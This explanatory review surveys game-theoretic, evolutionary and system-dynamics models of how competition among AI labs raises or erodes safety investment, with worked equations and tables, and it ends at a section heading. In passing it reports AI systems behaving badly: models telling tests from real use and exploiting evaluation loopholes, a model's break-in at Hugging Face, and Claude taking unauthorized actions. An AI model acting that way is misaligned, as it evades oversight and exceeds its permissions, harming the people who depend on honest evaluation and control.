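# Feedback loop models of AI competition and what they predict about safety investment

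## What it means for safety investment to reinforce or erode itself

Frontier labs, the companies building the most capable AI models, each decide how much to spend on making their systems less dangerous, taking their rivals into account. Months of extra testing may let a competitor release first. Skipping the tests may win customers, or lead to an accident that prompts regulators to act against the whole industry. Either choice changes the conditions under which every lab, including the one that made it, chooses next. Feedback loop models describe this process in equations or diagrams. Researchers use them to work out whether competition lowers safety investment, raises it, or lets it settle somewhere in between.

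*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out the most familiar argument, which is that competition drives safety investment down. When one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its expected market position improves and its competitors' positions worsen, so they come under pressure to match the cut. They all end up investing less in safety than they would like, in much the same relative positions as before. This is a race to the bottom, whereas in a race to the top labs match each other's safety improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

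### Five kinds of safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power or pre-release testing time that a developer spends, or the speed it gives up, to lower the risk from its AI systems. A developer can increase one of these investments while cutting another.

Spending is the obvious measure of safety investment, but outsiders can rarely find the figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides three AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it could not separate out staffing. A safety budget also pays for staff and computers, so adding it to a count of safety researchers counts the same effort twice.

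Publications are a rough proxy for safety staffing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a language model to sort them into safety, capabilities and other, and estimated how the safety share changed over time. This method counts only what a lab chooses to publish. The lists also aren't directly comparable, because DeepMind's is an index of papers and the other two consist of posts on company websites.

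Computing power, or compute, is easier to measure. Anthropic tracks it partly because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. OpenAI says its new monitoring system for the riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The two percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of all its research compute and OpenAI's is an increase on selected work.

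Testing time is the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe it was. A month of testing probably provides less assurance now than it did then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

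Forgone speed is capability that a lab could have built by now but has not. It differs from testing time because a lab can test a finished model for months while training its successor at full speed. Constantin writes that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced at the end of November that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up.

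*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes pacing from safety research using a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, AI is safe as long as a developer's capability frontier stays below its "safety range", the highest capability the developer can handle safely. Safety research raises the safety range, while pacing holds down the frontier. Pacing also affects safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the models at each level of capability for safety work before stronger ones replace them.

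### Share, level and speed

A lab's safety share is the fraction of its total money, staff or compute that goes to safety, and its safety level is the absolute amount. The two can move in opposite directions in a fast-growing company. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If a lab with that growth cut its safety share from 10 percent to 1 percent (hypothetical figures), its safety spending would still rise from about $43 million to about $400 million a year.

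Modellers have to assume how safety work turns into safety, and their assumption affects whether a lab appears to become more careful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a lab that starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share also doubles in amount. But Gan assumes that the rate of safety learning depends on the share rather than the amount, so this growth alone doesn't speed up learning. A model in which learning depended on the amount would be more optimistic about the same lab.

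A higher safety share doesn't necessarily slow a lab down. If the extra safety compute would otherwise have served customers, capability research continues as before. If it would have gone to capability research, the frontier slows, but less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Labs may also respond to a safety requirement by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety. The labs then raise capability research to 75 percent, the model's ceiling, compared with 50 percent at the baseline. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6 percent, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit of the extra safety work.

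### Loops, stocks and resting points

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to where it began. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction, as when interest raises a bank balance and the larger balance earns more interest. In a balancing loop, the loop counteracts the change, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns off the heating. A loop is balancing if an odd number of its links reverse direction, meaning that an increase in the cause reduces the effect. Otherwise, it is reinforcing. If faster releases cause more accidents, accidents make managers more cautious, and caution slows releases, the loop is balancing because only the last link reverses direction.

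Safety knowledge is a stock, a quantity that accumulates, and safety research is the flow that adds to it. A lab that stops its safety research today keeps the knowledge it already has, so the harm from the cut appears later, when more capable models need protections that nobody has worked out. Modellers usually express this harm as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge scales down every later hazard, so compute used early for safety research reduces the hazard for longer.

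A lab's reaction function gives the safety level it finds best for each level its rival might choose. Economists call the two labs' choices strategic complements if each lab's best response is to move in the same direction as its rival, and strategic substitutes if it is to move in the opposite direction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. On a graph, it lies where the two labs' reaction functions cross. The equilibrium need not be a good outcome, since every lab in a race to the bottom may wish that all of them spent more on safety and still lose by being the only one to do so.

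### Three modelling traditions

Game theory assumes that each lab picks whatever serves it best, given what the others do. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, firms choose how much to invest in safety while anticipating the sales competition that follows. Two forces recur in such games. The first is the contest, a rivalry for a prize such as market leadership in which one lab's gain is another's loss. The contest alone drives the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises that model as one in which cutting safety to win encourages competitors to do the same. The second force is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. Game theory is good at predicting how the equilibrium shifts when the prize grows or another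 lab enters, but weaker at explaining how labs reach it. Many of the models are static, with each firm deciding only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by letting risk build up during the race and letting rivals see each other's internal progress only after a delay.

Evolutionary models replace the lab that calculates its best strategy with a population of developers who each follow a simple habit, such as always taking precautions. Habits that earn more spread by imitation, and developers occasionally switch at random. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), pairs of teams repeatedly choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development and split a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. SAFE development costs more and is slower. Such models can predict which habits become common in the long run and how much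 risk or reward would change that outcome, but not what a particular company will do next year. A large population of imitators is also an awkward fit for an industry with a handful of frontier labs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models largely assume winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems may end up coexisting.

System dynamics, which grew out of the study of industrial management in the 1950s, describes a system in terms of stocks, flows and delays. In a model of AI competition, the stocks are things like capability, safety knowledge and regulation. The modeller writes a rule for each decision, such as "regulators tighten requirements two years after a serious accident", and a computer calculates how the whole system changes in small time steps. This shows how the system develops over time, which game theory tends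 to skip, including overshoots and cycles that arise because a correction comes too late. The rules are the weak point, because the method doesn't explain why a lab would keep following a rule once it could see where the rule was leading, and the numbers in the rules are often guesses.

### Two labs that watch each other

A small example shows most of what these models have in common. It has an old relative in the arms-race equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, in which, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes them, each side's armament grows with the rival's stock and its own cost holds it back. Replace weapons with safety. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of compute that two labs give to safety, and let each lab follow a straight-line reaction function:

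s₁ = a₁ + b·s₂

s₂ = a₂ + b·s₁

The number a is what a lab would do if its rival did nothing at all. It reflects the lab's own convictions, its customers and the law. The number b is how strongly the lab responds: with b = 0.5, it adds half a point to its share for every point its rival adds. Solving the two equations together gives

s₁ = (a₁ + b·a₂) / (1 − b²)

and the same for s₂ with the labels swapped. If both labs have a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, both settle at 10 percent.

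Now lab 1 loses some of its own motivation, and its a drops by one point, from 0.05 to 0.04. Its share falls from 10 percent to 9. Lab 2 sees this and moves to 9.5. Lab 1 then drops to 8.75 and lab 2 to about 9.4, and the steps keep shrinking until lab 1 settles at 8.67 percent and lab 2 at 9.33. The one-point drop in lab 1's a has lowered lab 1's share by 1.33 points and lab 2's by 0.67, even though lab 2's own motivation never changed.

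The table gives the final result of the same one-point drop for other values of b, in percentage points. (For both labs to start at 10 percent, a has to be 0.01 when b is 0.9, and 0.15 when b is −0.5.)

| b | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.33 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | −5.3 | −4.7 | −10.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

When b is positive, the labs' choices are complements and lab 1's cut spreads to lab 2. At b = 0.9, it roughly halves safety at both labs. Lab 1 completes nine tenths of its fall within two moves when b is 0.5 but needs eleven when b is 0.9, so an observer early in the process would badly underestimate the final drop. When b is negative, the choices are substitutes. Lab 2 raises its share to make up for lab 1, so the combined fall is smaller than the original cut. But lab 2's extra effort also gives lab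 1 a reason to relax further, so the loop reinforces lab 1's own cut, which grows to 1.33 points.

If b is above 1, each lab more than matches the other's changes, so the steps grow instead of shrinking. Suppose b is 1.2 and both labs start at 10 percent. If lab 1 cuts by one point to 9, lab 2 drops to 8.8, lab 1 drops to about 7.6, and so on until both reach zero. If lab 1 instead rises by one point to 11, lab 2 rises to 11.2, lab 1 rises to about 12.4, and both continue up to the limit set by their need to earn money.

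That symmetry holds for every value of b, so reversing the sign of the first push reverses every number in the table. The same responsiveness that spreads a cut also spreads an increase. Showing that labs copy each other is therefore not enough to predict a race to the bottom; one also has to know what gives the first push and in which direction. The size of b also matters for policy. A common rule, meaning one limit on speed or one safety requirement that binds every lab at once, has the most effect on close rivals who imitate each other. If such a rule added one point to both labs' a, each share would rise by 2 points at b = 0.5 and by 10 points at b = 0.9.

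Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to both safe and unsafe choices by their opponents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a Safe move, worth one step of progress, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps but with a growing private risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen Safe. In the terms of the example, b was positive. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, after neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses held up, and the players were individuals in a game rather than companies. The players could also see each other's moves, whereas real labs seldom publish their safety shares. Because a lab can only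 match what it can observe, labs may be more likely to copy each other's pauses and release dates than their budgets.

### Loops inside a lab, between labs and through society

The two-lab equations describe only the loop between competitors, but other loops run inside a single company. Labs use their current models to help build the next ones, so a better model can bring its successor sooner, which is a reinforcing loop in capability. Anthropic has started a trial meant to slow this loop. InfoQ reports that after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed that regulators require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Labs also have balancing loops, in which signs of danger lead a company to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical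 capabilities* cites two such signs as reasons for the company's August measures: its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

Between labs, the downward version is easy to find in the companies' own words. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if capability far outstripped safety research, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The upward version is harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) traces Anthropic's pause to incidents with its own models, disclosed in July, although the pause looked like matching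 because Anthropic disclosed it two weeks after OpenAI described its own. In the two-lab example, similar accidents would have raised a at both companies, and their shares would have risen together even with b at zero. This makes b hard to measure from the behaviour of real labs.

The widest loops pass through customers, employees, insurers, voters and governments. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. If a government acts on such a request by setting a common rule, an accident at one lab constrains all of them, which makes this a balancing loop. The loop is also slow. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still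 voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legally required.

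## Cutting safety to win a winner-take-all race

Much of the game theory of AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the first advanced AI will transform the world, so each team badly wants to build it first, and that teams can move faster by skimping on precautions. They then calculate how much safety each team gives up and how likely the race is to end in disaster.

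### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. In this model, a team that invests in safety therefore gives up speed, since each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit.

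The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with caution. If μ is 10, taking full precautions offsets a tenth of the best possible team's capability, and skipping them seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

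Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If both choose full safety, the stronger one wins by 0.3. If the weaker one cuts its safety to 0.6, it scores 0.3 against 0.2 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, changing only what the teams know about capability.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains it εes/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

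es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. The disaster risk is 1 − s.

Now let each team know its own capability x and nobody else's. It makes the same comparison, but its chance of winning depends on x. Capable teams spend part of their lead on safety, which bunches the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more rivals. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the gain and the cost balance when

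es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, so s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. The most capable team still wins, and on average its capability is n/(n + 1) of the maximum. As long as μ is below en − e + 1, the disaster risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and would then expect to earn about s − Δ. Letting the leader win would earn it (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams enter. For μ of at least e, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

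The table gives the risk of disaster that these formulas produce for μ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Knowledge also raises it, for a less obvious reason. At e = 1 an uninformed team chooses s = μ/n, while a team that knows its own capability chooses x/n. A team with the highest possible capability is therefore as careful as an uninformed one, and every other team is less careful. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, and the risk it adds only matters if it wins, so it has little reason to be careful.

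The harm from public knowledge comes from close races. With two teams at e = 1, the gap between them is large enough for full safety in only one race in nine. In five races out of nine, the gap is below 0.5, and disaster is then more likely than success.

Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the model's parameters. With private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With public knowledge, one close rival is enough to make the winner dangerous. The risk therefore falls much faster in the private case as capability becomes more important. At μ = 10, with two teams and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with private knowledge and 9.7 percent with public knowledge. Once μ is this high, adding teams lowers the risk in the private case, to 0.5 percent with five teams, because five teams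 are less likely than two to all be weak. At lower enmity, private knowledge can be the more dangerous case, as in the bottom two rows of the table.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret. In their 2016 paper in *AI & Society*, they made the policy lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

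### Whether safety ratchets down

Armstrong and colleagues also write in their 2013 report that a race lasting some time has "a persistent ratchet effect", with each team trimming its precautions slightly until they reach the Nash equilibrium. They assert this rather than show it with their model, in which teams choose only once. The model's payoffs can still be used to work out how a team would respond if a rival changed its precautions. The calculation below does this and is original to this section.

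Two uninformed teams with e = μ = 1 have an equilibrium safety of 0.50. Because e is 1, a team gains only by winning safely, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety. If the rival's safety t is below 0.50, a team that chooses safety s above t wins with probability (1 + t − s)²/2. Its payoff is highest at s = (1 + t)/3. A similar calculation covers rivals whose safety is above 0.50.

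| Rival's safety | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 |

The teams' safety choices are strategic complements, but each team only partly matches a change by its rival. In the terms of the earlier two-lab example, b is about one third when the rival cuts safety and about 0.6 when it makes a small increase. If one team slips from the equilibrium of 0.50 to 0.40 and the two then take turns responding, their choices run 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, and the cut dies out. If both teams start at full safety, their responses to each other take them from 1.00 to 0.82, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, and they eventually settle at 0.50. The ratchet can therefore lower safety to the equilibrium, but not below it.

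*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, predicting that competing national economies will push alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, down to the lowest workable level. It assumes that each country values being ahead more than being safe. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a team suffers fully from a disaster it causes, which gives it a reason to stop cutting safety.

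The ratchet fits better when capabilities are public. Suppose the capability gap Δ is 0.3, e is 1, both teams start at full safety, and each cuts by the smallest amount that wins. The laggard drops to 0.69, the leader to 0.99, the laggard to 0.68, and so on for about seventy rounds, until the leader is at 0.30 and the laggard at zero. Each team matches the other's cuts in full because even the smallest difference in score decides the race. The leader's safety still stops falling at Δ/e, but that floor is near zero between closely matched enemies.

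### A single winner

The race in the model ends when one team builds the AI, whereas today's market has many suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, reports that a dozen suppliers share the usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, and that the largest has 19 percent. People who use such a service are probably more willing than most to switch, so the wider market may be more concentrated. Companies can also make money before the race ends. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that technology companies already benefit from having the best AI at each stage.

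A defender of the model can answer that today's market shares are weak evidence of who would control a far more powerful system. Enmity (e) can also represent a partly shared prize. If losers keep half the value, e is 0.5, and the risk for two teams with public capabilities falls from 52 to 30 percent. Relaxing the winner-take-all assumption therefore weakens the result but does not reverse it.

It is harder to model a loser that carries on and builds its own dangerous system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, list this among the limits of their own model, in which two states decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause. Their main criticism of Armstrong's model is that it doesn't let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the harm from a disaster, C, exceed it. If a racing state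 wins, the risk of disaster is 15 percent. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race where luck matters little, their formulas imply that each prefers to pause if its rival does once C passes about 1.6, but would pause alone only if C were above about 8.9. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race between states as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race whatever the other did.

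Yet the larger C departs less from Armstrong's model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Armstrong's scale runs from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory, and on that scale a worse disaster amounts to lower enmity. In a winner-take-all race, enmity e equals 1/(1 + C), so the two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. The trust dilemma arises because states can only race or pause.

### Safety that costs speed

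In the score c − s, every precaution counts against a team. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted this, arguing that developers need some safety to end up with a working system, because a carelessly built one may let useless or malicious programs thrive. This objection holds for precautions that help a team more than they slow it down, but a racing team would take those anyway, and the model is about the precautions beyond them.

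However, research could reduce how much progress developers give up for those precautions. If it halves the progress lost to full safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ, and risk falls in all three versions of the model. Racing leaves less time for safety research, including the risk evaluations that developers use, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, to learn when to hold back.

### One choice, made once

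Real labs revise their precautions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a lab might spend much more on safety if its leaders believed that their current or upcoming work threatened human survival. The participant saw this as a reason to doubt that knowing one's own capability raises risk. Armstrong and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that one could model the process over time, but they thought the simple version was enough for useful insights.

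Models that include time bring in new considerations. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide how far to scale up a dangerous technology before stopping. In the basic version, stopping ends the danger, and a higher risk at every stage shortens the race. In a variant where firms stay exposed after they stop, restraint depends on how fast the risk grows, so a severe but constant risk doesn't stop the race. If firms can restart, their threats to do so can prolong the race. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci let firms choose when to deploy. A first-mover advantage can make firms release too early, but a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, a benefit that waiting doesn't have in Armstrong's model.

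*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) criticizes this whole family of models on the grounds that labs choose their capability too. Developers buy staff and computing power in competitive markets, so a powerful chip supplier could influence how safely they behave. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms shift resources towards speed, and the risk of catastrophe once someone reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The warning about extra competitors therefore still holds when firms choose their speed.

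### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong's public-information case, a close race is always more dangerous than an uneven one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that an uneven race can be more dangerous when the players have time to learn. They model two states competing to deploy a risky technology for military or political advantage, but note that firms face similar pressures.

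Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work, so a state can benefit from waiting, unlike in a one-shot race.

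Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. The laggard can deploy only a crude version that it barely understands, but if it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at less risk. Whether it deploys the crude version depends on enmity and on how well that version works. When both are high, the laggard deploys it, so catching up would reduce the overall risk. When either is low, the laggard waits to deploy until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is low enough, both states wait for the safe version and there is no risk.

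Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is level with a rival has a fair chance without cheating, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up. A runner who is a little way back can win only by cutting a corner. People who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also behaved less safely. The leading player may respond by deploying sooner, to end the race before the one behind causes a disaster. Among AI labs, this suggests that the developer most likely to cut safety is a strong second-tier one that would lose a great deal by coming second, rather than the leader or a distant follower.

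The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, when the two states are at different levels, both hold back if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard still holds back. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment would be safer. Further improvements would lower the total risk, because the states would already be deploying everything they can. At high enmity, states are more likely to do this from the start, so safety research is less likely to backfire.

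These are best-case results because, when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest risk. Real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

### Luck and secrecy

Armstrong's winner is always the team with the highest score, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state that leads by d in capability minus safety wins with probability

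1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result becomes Armstrong's.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning when the outcome depends mostly on luck. Luck also changes one of Armstrong and colleagues' findings about information, since public knowledge of capabilities is now riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness (m) is 6, and public knowledge is safer when m is lower. A race in which teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, is still at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own.

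This happens because the danger comes from different players. When capabilities are public, it comes from closely matched rivals who cut safety to edge ahead. If luck makes a small edge nearly worthless, both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and they keep gambling for longer as the role of luck grows. Openness helps for different reasons in other models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain pacing.

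Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was well behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the rush. Information had the opposite effect when the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and set off the space race. There is only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it.

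The atomic bomb programme suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government was soon spending heavily to speed up the work. If AI developers similarly become surer of what it takes to build the systems they are racing for, the model predicts more pressure to cut safety, and more harm from revealing that two labs are close in the race.

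Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs risky tests, each state's caution protects it less, because its rival controls part of the risk. With enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for the risk, uninformed states choose 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's safety counts (unless the ceiling of 1 applies). Because of this hazard externality, assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster can understate the danger.

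### Sharing the winner's profits

In most of these models, risk falls when losing is less bad for a firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, tests one way to make losing less bad. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to Armstrong's model, along with a number w for how little firms value the donations. At w = 0 a firm values the donations as much as keeping the money, and at w = 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster.

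The clause leaves the race unchanged except that it multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

The leader's safety, which was Δ/e, rises accordingly. In a race between two firms with public capabilities, a gap of 0.3, e = 1 and w = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.30 without a promise, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. A promise to donate half the profits cuts effective enmity to 0.625 and raises safety to 0.48. The leader gives up some of the prize but is more likely to survive to collect it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The loser's rises from zero to 0.14. A promise of about 80 percent produces full safety and gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.68.

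The donations work by benefiting the loser as well as the winner. If firms saw no value in them (w = 1), effective enmity and safety would stay the same, however much the winner gave away. A tax on the winner's profits would also leave safety unchanged in this model if the revenue were spent on nothing the firms cared about.

Firms gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues calculate the highest w at which firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead still benefit from promising to donate everything. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, their formula gives 0.76 for two firms and 0.95 for five. In a five-firm race, each firm expects so little without the clause that it would sign even if it considered donating everything barely better than a disaster. Once capabilities are known, firms usually still prefer the clause they signed to having none. But a leader that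 would have been fairly safe anyway can be worse off with the clause, because it gives up profits for little extra safety. If firms pledge everything and w is 0.4, any leader whose safety would otherwise have been above 0.6 is better off without the clause.

Bova and colleagues propose that the promise take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. Enforcement is harder, because the winner of such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The size of the gain in safety also depends on the assumption that the competitor with the top score always wins. Safety responds strongly to enmity in that version of the race. They do not test the promise in a race where luck matters.

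## How imitation spreads safe or unsafe development

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety by calculating what serves them best. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy those who earn more, so an industry can end up cutting safety even if no company ever worked out that this was a good idea.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race of this kind. Later studies have extended the model to networks, sanctions and voluntary pledges.

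### One round of the race

Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost c per round, and a safe developer moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, or the two share it if they tie.

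The table gives a developer's earnings from one round, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1.0 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2.0 |

A developer earns 1.4 more by playing unsafe than by playing safe, whatever its rival does. Of that, 1 is the saved cost of precautions and 0.4 comes from a larger market share. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because they split the same market without paying for precautions. In a single round, therefore, neither developer has any reason to be safe, and the two have no reason to agree on safety either.

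Developers have a reason to take precautions because ignoring them risks a setback. A developer that ignores precautions in every round has a probability p of losing everything it has earned, and one that ignores them in half the rounds has a probability of p/2. In the main version of the model, one developer's setback does not affect its rival's earnings.

Han and colleagues put 100 such developers in a population where any two may race each other. A developer A that compares itself with a developer B copies B's habit with probability

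1/(1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f is average earnings and β sets how much earnings matter. If β is 0.1, A copies a developer that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent, and one that earns 30 more with a probability of 95 percent. It also makes mistakes, copying a developer that earns 10 less 27 percent of the time. Very occasionally, a developer switches habits at random. The model's prediction is the share of time that the population spends in each habit over the long run.

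### Where safety spreads and where it doesn't

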